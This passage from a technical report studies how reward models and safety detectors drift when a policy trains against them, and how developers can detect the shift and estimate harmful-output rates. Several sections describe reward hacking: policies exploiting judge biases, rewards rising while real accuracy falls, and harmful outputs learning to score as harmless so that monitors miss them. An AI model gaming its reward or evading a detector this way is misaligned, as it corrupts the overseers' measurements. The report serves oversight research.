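Base rates matter for the threshold that Meta's team placed on the safety reward. Any response with a safety score below 0.15 received its safety score as its reward instead of its helpfulness score. On the safety test set, 55% of unsafe responses fell below this threshold, and 89% of the responses below it were unsafe. If, for illustration, half the test responses were unsafe, the false-positive rate would be about 7%. If training then reduced the unsafe share to 5% without changing either error rate, only 30% of the responses below the threshold would be unsafe.

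Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent production system at Meta in *CharacterFlywheel*. They developed 15 versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and trained reward models on fresh data in each development cycle. In week-long trials with real users, seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch raised engagement. These results, too, come from reward models that changed along with the policy.

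### A calibrated judge scored against the answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor provide the most detailed on-policy measurements. They built the judge they tested, a language model of about 27 billion parameters with an added output layer that returns a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. The answer key served as ground truth. It did not affect the reward in these runs, but the researchers logged whether each answer matched the key, which gave 25,600 labelled on-policy samples per full run.

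For comparison, they trained another policy with a softmax judge built on the same language model. This judge received the same prompt and calibration data, but took its probability from the language model's next-token probabilities for the option letters. In another run, they used their own judge on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed.

| | Their judge, main run | Softmax judge, main run | Their judge, hard problems |
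|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.11 |
| Mean score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 | +0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.89 |

In the main run, their judge had about half the calibration error of the softmax judge and a lower Brier score (the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome), 0.077 against 0.106. It was overconfident on the hard problems, where its mean score was 0.28 but only 17% of answers were correct.

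The calibration error on the hard problems equals the difference between the mean score and the true accuracy. The scores must therefore be too high in nearly every bin, because errors in opposite directions would cancel in the mean but not in the calibration error. A fall in the base rate produces this pattern because, under label shift, it lowers the true probability for every score.

A rough calculation shows how much of the error the base rate could explain. The calibration answers were 36% correct, and on mathematics answers from the same collection the judge had an AUROC of 0.877. Assume that its scores, on the log-odds scale, follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. If the judge is calibrated, these two numbers determine both curves. Correct answers then score 0.63 on average and incorrect ones 0.21. Changing only the base rate, from 36% to 17%, gives these predictions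 for the hard problems:

| | Predicted from label shift alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 68% | 65% |
| Incorrect answers that the judge accepts | 12% | 9–10% |
| AUROC | 0.877 | 0.89 |

The match suggests that most of the overconfidence on hard problems came from the lower base rate. It could be partly luck, since it rests on one run, rounded figures and an assumed shape for the curves. The base rate was low mainly because of the choice of problems, and training changed it much less.

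The same calculation fails for the main run. The policy began at 72% accuracy on held-out problems, and its accuracy was probably somewhat lower on the training problems, which excluded the two easiest levels. For any accuracy between 60% and 72%, label shift alone would make the judge's mean score 14 to 21 points too low, but it was only 4 to 6 points too low. The likely reason is that this policy's right and wrong answers were easier to tell apart than those in the calibration set, as the higher AUROC indicates. The shift from the calibration set to the main run therefore changed the answers within each class, which in this case reduced the judge's error.

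Within the main run, the difference between score and accuracy stayed nearly constant for all 100 steps. This was an easy test, though, because held-out accuracy rose by less than five points, and with the class averages calculated above, a five-point rise in the base rate would change the difference by less than three points. A run that reduces harmful outputs from 20% to 2% would be a much harder test of a judge's calibration.

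Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the mathematics calibration to answers in other subjects, without any training. On programming tasks, 60% of answers were correct, compared with 36% in the calibration set, so label shift would have made the judge underconfident. But only 74% of the answers with raw scores above 0.9 were correct, and the calibration still gives all of these answers scores of about 0.85 or higher. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this overconfidence to errors that a hidden test would catch but that a model cannot detect by reading the code without running it.

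Each run used a single random seed, and the policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter model working only on mathematics. The results show that a frozen judge can stay fairly well calibrated while a policy learns, but they are limited evidence that this would hold for other policies or subjects.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured verifiers' error rates separately for correct and incorrect answers. They gave 15 language models problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model verify answers from all 15. They used known correct answers to determine which of the models' answers were right. Each verifier judged a sample that was half correct and half incorrect where possible, so differences in base rate had little influence on the comparison.

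Verifiers accepted most correct answers from every model, and slightly more from the stronger ones. They also accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers from stronger models. On mathematics, the same verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, had a false-positive rate of 0.32 on answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 on those written by Qwen3-32B.

Different models fail on different problems, which could have distorted this comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured rejection rates only on problems where every model had produced at least one wrong answer. They traced the decline to the kinds of mistakes involved. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that point, so the wrong solution reads well.

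An error of this size would make a correction that assumed label shift badly wrong. Suppose a team measures a verifier's false-positive rate as 0.32 and its sensitivity as 0.95, then moves to a stronger policy for which the false-positive rate is 0.83 and the sensitivity is unchanged. If 60% of the new policy's answers are correct, the verifier accepts 90% of all answers. Estimating accuracy from that acceptance rate with the old error rates would give 92%.

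Problem difficulty mainly affects how often verifiers reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A policy that starts to solve harder problems will therefore produce more correct answers of the kind that verifiers reject.

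These comparisons are between different models, some far apart in ability. A single training run usually changes a policy much less. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted barely changed over 50 steps. The risk is greater when a team keeps the same judge from one generation of models to the next.

### Rewards that rise without real improvement

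In some training runs, the reward and actual performance diverge. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports an example. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a task as well as, or instead of, the final result. The researchers trained one on 10,000 attempts by the starting policy, then used it to train the policy further. The process reward on validation tasks kept rising, while the actual success rate peaked and then fell.

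If error rates had stayed fixed, the average reward should have fallen along with the success rate, so label shift cannot describe this run. The researchers suggested that the policy may have drifted too far from the attempts they had trained the reward model on, or that there may have been too few of those attempts for the reward model to generalise well.

Gupta and Joshi also report that when Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model in advance and left it unchanged, it lost accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeded. We cannot tell from overall accuracy alone whether its error rates changed. A result in the survey that is easier to interpret comes from a policy trained against a process reward model. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward, so much of that gain had come from wording that the reward model favoured.

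Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed this process in more detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions using a frozen judge that decided whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric. The judge was weak in some runs (GPT-4o-mini) and strong in others (GPT-OSS-120B). They treated the judgments of three frontier models from different companies as ground truth. These judgments matched those of expert graders about as well as human graders typically match one another.

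Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint were rejected by all three reference models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science. The weak judge's medical result was similar for policies two and four times as large.

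The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even when the judge's error rates are constant, so the increase may not reflect a growing false-positive rate. Suppose a judge credits every criterion that an answer meets and a random 10% of those it doesn't. Between two early checkpoints, the policy learns to meet 100 more criteria, and 700 remain unmet. The judge newly credits 90 criteria correctly and 63 incorrectly, so 41% of the new credits are wrong. Between two later checkpoints, the policy learns to meet only 20 more, and 600 remain unmet. The judge newly credits 18 correctly and 54 incorrectly, so 75% are wrong.

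The average rewards are better evidence that the weak judge's error rates changed. The reward it gave kept rising after the reference models' reward had levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. The errors included crediting criteria that the answer only partly met, treating implied points as stated, and accepting related but different points. The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges. The policy mostly led its judge to make more of the errors it already made, much as in case B.

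The medical run had problems even with the strong judge. Reference models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, models from the same panel preferred the original policy on 78.4%. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. A judge's error rates against the rubric can therefore stay stable while the rubric becomes a worse measure of quality.

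### Majority votes as a reward

Some methods replace the separate classifier with a vote. The policy answers the same problem several times, and every answer that agrees with the most common result earns a reward. The voting rule is fixed, but the votes come from the policy, so the resulting classifier changes with the policy.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They measured reward accuracy, the share of answers for which the vote and the answer key gave the same reward. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained on the answer key. Then reward accuracy and test performance declined while the voting reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps.

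Much of this fall could happen even if no majority answer changed from right to wrong. Early in training, wrong answers to a problem are scattered, so most of them differ from the majority answer and correctly receive no reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of rewards were. Training then makes the policy's answers more alike. Once all its answers to a problem are the same, they all receive the reward, and reward accuracy equals the share of problems on which the majority is right. In that experiment, complete agreement on the initial majority answers would reduce reward accuracy from 92% to 37%.

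At that point, the vote accepts every answer, right or wrong, as in the limit of case B, and Youden's J is 0.

The outcome depends heavily on the model and the amount of data. In experiments by He and colleagues, reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 for one already fine-tuned model but fell almost to zero by step 200 for a related base model. The collapse occurred with 512 or more training problems but not with 128 or fewer.

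In another test, a policy checked its own answers to arithmetic puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the check, then recovered and stabilised above 0.5. True performance rose throughout. A temporary fall in accuracy therefore does not prove that a run has failed, although 0.5 is still a low level of agreement.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

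Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from a classifier's errors depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce them than on how common they are. A false positive is exploitable if it depends on a feature of the output that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce. In controlled arithmetic experiments, the damage grew with how often the feature appeared at the start and how much more reward it brought than the alternatives. One planted error reduced accuracy to 0.6% and another left it stuck at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. When a feature earned the false reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

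Chance also affects the outcome. In one set of ten runs against the same kind of judge, five collapsed onto outputs that the judge wrongly accepted, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next run with the same judge will succeed. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A judge's error rates may therefore look stable for hundreds of steps and then change quickly.

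Some systematic errors do not grow during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which unit tests for programming tasks accepted some wrong programs. The faulty tests inflated the training reward, but false-positive reward did not increase over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out tests was unaffected. The policy apparently could not learn a general strategy for exploiting these errors.

The choice of ground truth matters most in this kind of research. When one group trained policies against stronger judges that reasoned before answering, the policies learned to fool the separate judge the group used as the reference. If a model supplies the ground truth, a stable error rate could mean that the judge being tested and the reference judge are making the same mistake.

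### Drift in a model's internal representations

Some detectors take as input a language model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. If the embeddings come from the policy, updating the policy can change the detector's input even when the text stays the same.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied this risk with synthetic drift. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings of online comments, froze it, and added noise to the embeddings of the test comments. They did not train or update a policy. They used human toxicity ratings as ground truth, and toxic and non-toxic comments were equally common throughout. At a noise level of 0.02, the AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence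 above 0.8.

The base rate never changed, so this failure cannot be label shift. The paper describes the noise as a rotation of about one degree, but its formula for random noise implies a much larger one. The formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates of an embedding of length 1. The noise is therefore about 60% as long as the embedding and rotates it by roughly 30 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that real updates may cause a different kind of drift.

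The experiment shows that a classifier can remain confident after it has stopped working. It leaves open whether ordinary training causes this much drift, and it does not directly apply to detectors that take only the policy's text as input.

### Which findings fit label shift

Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems fits label shift best, because a change in the base rate alone closely predicts the judge's errors. The results for the strong rubric judge and the faulty unit tests are compatible with stable error rates, but neither study reports enough to confirm that the rates were stable. The clearest evidence against stable error rates comes from differences between weak and strong models, and from runs in which the reward rose but true performance did not.

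In all the training runs described here, the classifier under study supplied at least part of the reward. In none of them was a separate detector tracked through training while an exact checker supplied the reward, the setup where label shift is most plausible. The contradictions therefore show what happens when a policy trains against a classifier, but they are much weaker evidence about classifiers that only monitor.

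| Study | What stayed fixed | What served as truth | What the researchers measured | Relation to label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Preference model, in the calibration tests | Human comparisons | Calibration on pairs | Failures at high scores do not fit |
| *Llama 2* | Nothing for long, because of regular updates | Human ratings and comparisons | Calibration and overall accuracy | No test of a frozen classifier |
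| Nie and colleagues | Nothing for long, because of new reward models in each cycle | User engagement in live trials | Engagement with each new version | No test of a frozen classifier |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, main run | Judge and its calibration | Answer key | Base rate, calibration and AUROC | Does not fit alone, because answers were easier to judge |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, hard problems | Judge and its calibration | Answer key | Base rate, calibration, AUROC and both error rates | Fits closely |
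| Zhou and colleagues | Each verifier, across 15 models | Known correct answers | Both error rates | Contradicts |
| *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* | Process reward model | Task success | Average reward and success rate | Contradicts |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | Judge and rubrics | Three frontier models | Average rewards and share of new credits that were wrong | Contradicts |
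| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge | Judge and rubrics | Three frontier models | Average rewards and share of new credits that were wrong | Compatible |
| He and colleagues | Voting rule, but not the votes | Answer key | Overall accuracy, average reward and success rate | Contradicts |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Classifier, comments and base rate | Human toxicity ratings | AUROC and calibration | Contradicts, under synthetic drift |

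## Detecting a shift from unlabelled outputs

During a training run, developers rarely know which outputs are harmful or correct, but they can get the classifier's scores for as many outputs as they want to sample. A change in the distribution of scores is evidence that the policy's outputs have changed, although it may not be clear how.

### The basic procedure

1. At calibration, the developers save their prompts and the classifier's score for every output. This is the reference sample.
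2. At a later checkpoint, they sample outputs from the current policy on the same prompts, with the same sampling settings.
3. The same frozen classifier scores the new outputs.
4. A two-sample test compares the two sets of scores. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution.

The prompts need to be the same because a more provocative set would raise harmfulness scores even if the policy had not changed.

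Standard tests treat every output as independent, but several outputs for one prompt tend to be alike. Eight outputs for each of 1,000 prompts therefore give less information than one output for each of 8,000 prompts. A permutation test can allow for this by randomly swapping the old and new batches of outputs for each prompt and recalculating the difference. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) similarly kept the four images from each mammogram exam together whenever they sampled or permuted the data.

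### Black box shift detection

Lipton and colleagues call this approach black box shift detection because it uses only a classifier's outputs. They assume that the shift is label shift, that every class in the target also occurs in the source, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. Their main result is that the base rates are then the same in source and target if and only if the distribution of predicted classes is the same.

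The proof relies on label shift leaving the error rates within each class unchanged, so the same matrix converts base rates into predicted shares before and after the shift. If that matrix is invertible, two different sets of base rates never produce the same predicted shares. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever both classes occur in the source and Youden's J is not zero. In the harmfulness example, J is 0.85, so each extra percentage point of harmful outputs adds 0.85 points to the flagged share.

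A second result holds even without the label shift assumption. If the distribution of outputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any fixed classifier's scores. A real difference in the distribution of scores therefore means that the outputs have changed in some way. However, outputs can also change a great deal without affecting the distribution of scores.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, developers can compare the two flagged shares with a test of proportions. For scores, Lipton and colleagues suggest several options, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. This gap is the largest difference in flagged share at any threshold. Either way, the test compares one number per example instead of whole images or texts, which helps because two-sample tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

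Lipton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, then removed some of the fives from one of the two samples they compared. When they removed none, the p-values were uniformly distributed, so a test at the 5% level would give a false alarm 5% of the time. When they removed half, the method detected the change more often than a leading test that compared the images directly. It did nearly as well as a test that used the true labels, and its power increased as they trained the network more.

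### Later comparisons

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (*Failing Loudly*, 2018) compared many shift detectors on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They simulated image noise, rotations, adversarial attacks and changes in class proportions. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each predicted class probability and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A two-class detector needs only one test, because its two probabilities sum to one. The method remains a standard baseline, for example in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data.

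With 1,000 target samples, the method detected 70% of the simulated shifts, compared with 46% for a test on the predicted classes alone. When Rabanser and colleagues changed only the class proportions, by removing images of one class, the method detected just 40% of the shifts with 1,000 samples and 70% with 10,000. Some of these shifts were very small, since removing a tenth of the images in one of ten classes lowers that class's share by about one percentage point.

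Roschewitz and colleagues found a different pattern in medical images. Tests on classifier outputs were best at detecting a change in how common a disease was, but often missed other changes. In chest X-ray data, these tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of female patients. On samples of 250 mammography exams, they detected 25% of changes in scanner type, while nearly all tests on general image features detected at least 80%.

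A harmfulness detector may give the same scores after a policy changes its style. Developers could look for such changes by comparing embeddings from a fixed text encoder. But training is supposed to change the policy's text, so this test would probably find a difference in almost every run. Score-based tests are more useful as an alarm because they ignore many changes that do not affect the classifier.

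### How many outputs a test needs

Suppose developers recalibrate the harmfulness detector after training, when 2% of outputs are harmful and the detector flags 6.7%. They save a new reference sample and continue training. If the harmful share then rises to 3% and the error rates stay the same, the detector flags 7.55%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, each sample needs about

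n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The formula assumes independent outputs.

| Change in harmful share | Change in flagged share | Outputs needed per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 2% | 22% to 6.7% | About 80 |
| 2% to 5% | 6.7% to 9.25% | About 1,800 |
| 2% to 3% | 6.7% to 7.55% | About 14,000 |
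| 2% to 3%, with a perfect detector | 2% to 3% | About 3,800 |

The large improvement from the original training run is easy to detect, but a small relapse afterwards is not. The detector's errors nearly quadruple the sample size needed, mainly because false positives add noise. If the reference sample is large enough to make its sampling error negligible, the new sample needs only about 7,000 outputs.

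With 1,000 outputs in each sample, the test would miss a rise from 2% to 3% nearly nine times in ten. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, and a confidence interval for the difference is more informative. However, repeating the test at every checkpoint makes false alarms accumulate.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs even more data for this example. At the 5% level, it requires a gap of about 1.36 × √(2/n) between the two score distributions, or 1.6 percentage points with 14,000 outputs per sample. Under label shift, a one-point change in the base rate changes the flagged share by at most one point at any threshold, so the test would usually miss it. Comparing flagged shares at a threshold chosen in advance is better for detecting a small change in a rare class, though the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is better when developers do not know where the scores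 will change.

### What the flagged share cannot show

A flagged share of 7.55% does not prove that harm has increased. If 2% of outputs are still harmful but the false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 5.9%, the detector also flags about 7.55%. This could happen if the policy started to discuss dangerous subjects more frankly without giving harmful advice.

A stable flagged share can hide an increase in harm. Suppose that 3.8% of outputs are now harmful, nearly twice as many as before, but sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.50. The detector flags 1.9% of all outputs correctly and 4.8% wrongly, for a total of 6.7%. This is the same share as in the reference sample, so a larger sample would not reveal the increase in harm.

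This false reassurance is most likely when the detector supplies the reward, because training then mainly removes the harmful outputs that the detector recognises, much as in case B.

Some real changes are also harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, partly because people drew the sixes at slightly different angles. They judged that the difference did not matter for the classifier. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on objects photographed from one range of angles and evaluated it on objects photographed from another. The statistical test detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

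No test on unlabelled data can remove this ambiguity without assumptions about the kind of shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. Other signals can still make some explanations less plausible.

### Disagreement between classifiers

A second detector can reveal a fall in the first one's sensitivity if the two do not share the same weakness. Suppose the second detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and the detectors' errors are independent within each class. When 2% of outputs are harmful, 4.8% of outputs are flagged by the second detector but not the first. In the hidden-harm example, this share rises to 6.1%, although the first detector still flags 6.7% of outputs. Under label shift, no single base rate could produce both figures. About 5,000 outputs per sample would be enough to detect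 the rise.

Disagreement can also come from variants of a single classifier. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a classifier with a range of plausible final layers. Their method samples many versions of the final layer and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the classifier's average prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates on held-out source data.

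Nguyen and colleagues tested the disagreement method on three datasets where classifiers were known to lose accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, it detected the loss 74% of the time with 50 samples. Black box shift detection did so only 12% of the time, barely above the 10% false-alarm rate that the researchers allowed. The disagreement method raised few alarms on hospital records where accuracy had hardly changed over time, but its detection rate varied widely between runs on the smallest dataset.

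None of these tests involved a language model or a policy trained against the classifier. Such a policy may produce outputs that every version of the classifier scores wrongly in the same way, so disagreement between the versions would stay low.

### Length, format and unusual outputs

Simple features such as length, refusals and the use of lists are easy to track, and label shift restricts how their averages can change. If harmful outputs averaged 300 tokens at calibration and harmless ones 400, the overall average must stay between 300 and 400 under label shift. An average of 500 would mean that outputs in at least one class had become longer. That would be a good reason to check the error rates, although they may not have changed.

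The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* considers such features useful for finding known faults but warns that tracking faults one at a time is unsustainable. It also warns against relying on the overall KL divergence from the starting policy. A policy can adopt a flattering tone with very little effect on the total, and the total doesn't show whether a change is good or bad.

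Another approach is to count outputs that are unlike the starting policy's. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to keep only the information it needs to predict preferences. They measured how far each new response lay from the starting policy's responses in the model's internal representation, adjusting for how much those responses normally vary in each direction. They then calculated the share of new responses so distant that fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses should be as far away.

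Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to the original responses. Outliers could therefore reveal a new kind of output while it is still too rare to change the average score. But a large label shift could also increase the share of outliers if one class was rare at first and its outputs were distinctive. The method also requires a specially trained reward model.

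### Checking whether the scores fit a mixture

Developers can use the full set of scores to partly test the label shift assumption. Because the calibration outputs have labels, developers can make one histogram of scores for harmful outputs and another for harmless ones. Under label shift, the histogram of current scores should be a weighted average of these two, apart from sampling noise. If no weights fit, the distribution of scores within at least one class has changed.

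Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this into a formal test. The test finds the weights that bring the mixture closest to the current scores and measures the largest remaining gap between the cumulative distributions. It then simulates many datasets in which label shift holds and repeats the calculation on each. A real gap larger than nearly all the simulated gaps is evidence against label shift.

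A single accept-or-reject verdict is not enough for this check, because any flagged share between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity fits some base rate. Three score bands are enough, as this extension of the harmfulness example shows:

| Score band | Harmful outputs at calibration | Harmless outputs at calibration | Now: label shift, 2% harmful | Now: 3.8% harmful, missed ones score in the middle | Now: 3.8% harmful, missed ones score like harmless outputs |
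|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 80% | 78.5% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Middle | 6% | 15% | 14.8% | 16.2% | 14.8% |
| High (flagged) | 90% | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The flagged share is the same in all three current samples. If the newly missed harmful outputs score in the middle band, that band contains 16.2% of all outputs. No mixture of the two classes can produce this figure, because neither had more than 15% of its outputs there at calibration. The check can therefore detect the problem given enough data, but the number of calibration labels may limit it. With 800 labelled harmless outputs, the 15% estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, about as large as the discrepancy.

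If the missed harmful outputs instead have the same score distribution as harmless ones, a harmful share of 2% fits the histogram perfectly, and the check supports the wrong conclusion. Training against a detector favours harmful outputs that score this way.

Vaz and colleagues found the same blind spot in simulations. In one, negative examples had an average score of 0 and positive ones an average of 2, and 60% of the target examples were positive. The researchers varied the average score of the target's negative examples. The test had high power for most values, but not near 2. At 2, the negatives scored just like positives, so a mixture with 100% positives fitted the data perfectly.

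A failed check shows that the class distributions have changed, but the prior-odds correction may still be correct if their ratio at every score has not. The formula needs only this ratio and the new base rate. *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models* (Tasche, 2014) studies the same mixture as a way to forecast credit defaults from last year's scores. It shows that an exact fit is usually possible if the two distributions may change while their ratio at every score stays fixed.

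Developers can compare features as well as the classifier's scores. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples to match the estimated new class proportions, then comparing their features with those of the target examples. Roschewitz and colleagues built a similar procedure for medical images. If the adjustment removes the difference in features, they attribute the shift to a change in how common the disease is. With 1,000 images, they correctly identified such shifts 95% of the time and mixed shifts, in which the images had also changed, 85% of the time.

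Those images reflected ordinary changes in patients and equipment, and nobody had optimised them to mislead the classifier. Only target labels can confirm label shift, as *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) also notes. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) uses such labels to compare source and target examples within each true class.

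## Estimating the new base rate without new labels

A test on a classifier's scores can show that the outputs have changed, but developers usually want a number, such as the share of outputs that are now harmful. Under label shift, they can estimate this share from the labelled outputs they used for calibration and the classifier's scores on current outputs. Statisticians call this quantification. Some estimators correct for the classifier's known error rates, while others find the base rate that best explains the current scores. All of them can give precise but wrong estimates if training has changed the outputs within a class.

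### Reversing the error rates

The simplest estimator is the correction that turned a flagged share of 6.7% into the true harmful share of 2% in the harmfulness example:

estimated base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

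Suppose the detector's false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 6% without anyone noticing. The detector then flags 7.7% of outputs, and the formula gives 3.2% although only 2% are harmful. An unnoticed fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.81 would lower the estimate only from 2% to 1.8%. When a class is rare, it is therefore more important to get the false-positive rate right than the sensitivity.

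Sampling error comes from both sets of data. If π is the base rate, the variance of the estimate is roughly

[flagged × (1 − flagged) ÷ m + (1 − π)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ n₀ + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ n₁] ÷ J²

where m is the number of current outputs, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration data. With 1,000 current outputs, 800 labelled harmless ones and 200 labelled harmful ones, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. Ten times as many current outputs would reduce it only to 0.9 points, because the uncertainty about the false-positive rate would remain. Scoring more outputs is cheap, but after a few thousand it hardly helps.

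With the smaller sample, the estimate would also fall below zero about 6% of the time. This happens whenever the detector flags fewer outputs than expected from its measured false-positive rate. Developers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but some outputs may still be harmful.

The same formula works with average scores in place of verdicts. The average score of the negative class replaces the false-positive rate, and the difference between the two class averages replaces J. Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics runs show how much the estimate depends on the label shift assumption. The bell-curve calculation above gave average scores of 0.63 for correct answers and 0.21 for incorrect ones, a difference of 0.42. On hard problems, the judge's average score was 0.28, so the estimated accuracy is (0.28 − 0.21) ÷ 0.42, or 17%, which matches the measured accuracy.

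In the main run, the correction would have made the estimate much worse. The judge's average score was about 5 points below the true accuracy, which was probably between 60% and 72%. The corrected estimate would have been 81% if the true accuracy was 60%, and above 100% if it was 72%. Answers within each class had become easier to judge, and the formula would have treated this as a higher success rate.

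### More than two classes

Some judges sort outputs into several classes, such as harmless, borderline and harmful. Black box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues developed alongside their detection test, extends the two-class formula to this case:

1. On the labelled source outputs, calculate the share of all outputs that falls into each combination of verdict and true class. These shares form the confusion matrix C.
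2. On the current outputs, calculate the share that receives each verdict. These shares form the vector μ.
3. Solve the equations C × w = μ. Each entry of w is the importance weight of a class, which is its new base rate divided by its old one.
4. Multiply each weight by the old base rate to get the new one.

In the harmfulness example, 18% of source outputs were harmful and flagged, and 4% were harmless and flagged. Another 2% were harmful and unflagged, and 76% were harmless and unflagged. The equations are

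0.18 × w(harmful) + 0.04 × w(harmless) = 0.067

0.02 × w(harmful) + 0.76 × w(harmless) = 0.933

The solution is 0.1 for harmful outputs and 1.225 for harmless ones. Multiplying these by the old base rates of 20% and 80% gives estimated new base rates of 2% and 98%.

The method relies on the same assumptions as the detection test, including an invertible confusion matrix. The matrix can't be inverted if a judge gives mildly and severely harmful outputs the same mix of verdicts, because any split between those two classes then fits the data equally well. Merging the two classes solves the problem. The classifier does not need to be accurate or calibrated, but a better one gives more precise estimates.

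Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as both samples grow. They also bound the error:

squared error of the weights ≤ (constant ÷ σ²) × [(‖w‖² × log n) ÷ n + (k × log m) ÷ m]

Here n is the number of labelled source outputs, m the number of current outputs, k the number of classes, and ‖w‖² the sum of the squared weights. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, measures how far the matrix is from having no inverse. If σ halves, the factor outside the brackets quadruples.

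Even for a perfect classifier, σ cannot exceed the base rate of the rarest class in the source. In the harmfulness example, σ is 0.18, close to its maximum of 0.20. If the developers had calibrated the same detector on data with only 2% harmful outputs, σ would be about 0.018, and the factor 1/σ² would be 100 times larger. A calibration set should therefore contain plenty of examples of every class. Under label shift, developers can include more harmful outputs, because error rates within each class do not depend on the class proportions. But they have to sample at random within each class, because using only the most blatant cases would overstate sensitivity.

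The bound applies only if n is larger than 80 × log(n) ÷ σ². In the example, that requires about 25,000 labelled outputs. Inversion can work with far fewer, but without the theorem's guarantee.

### Maximum likelihood

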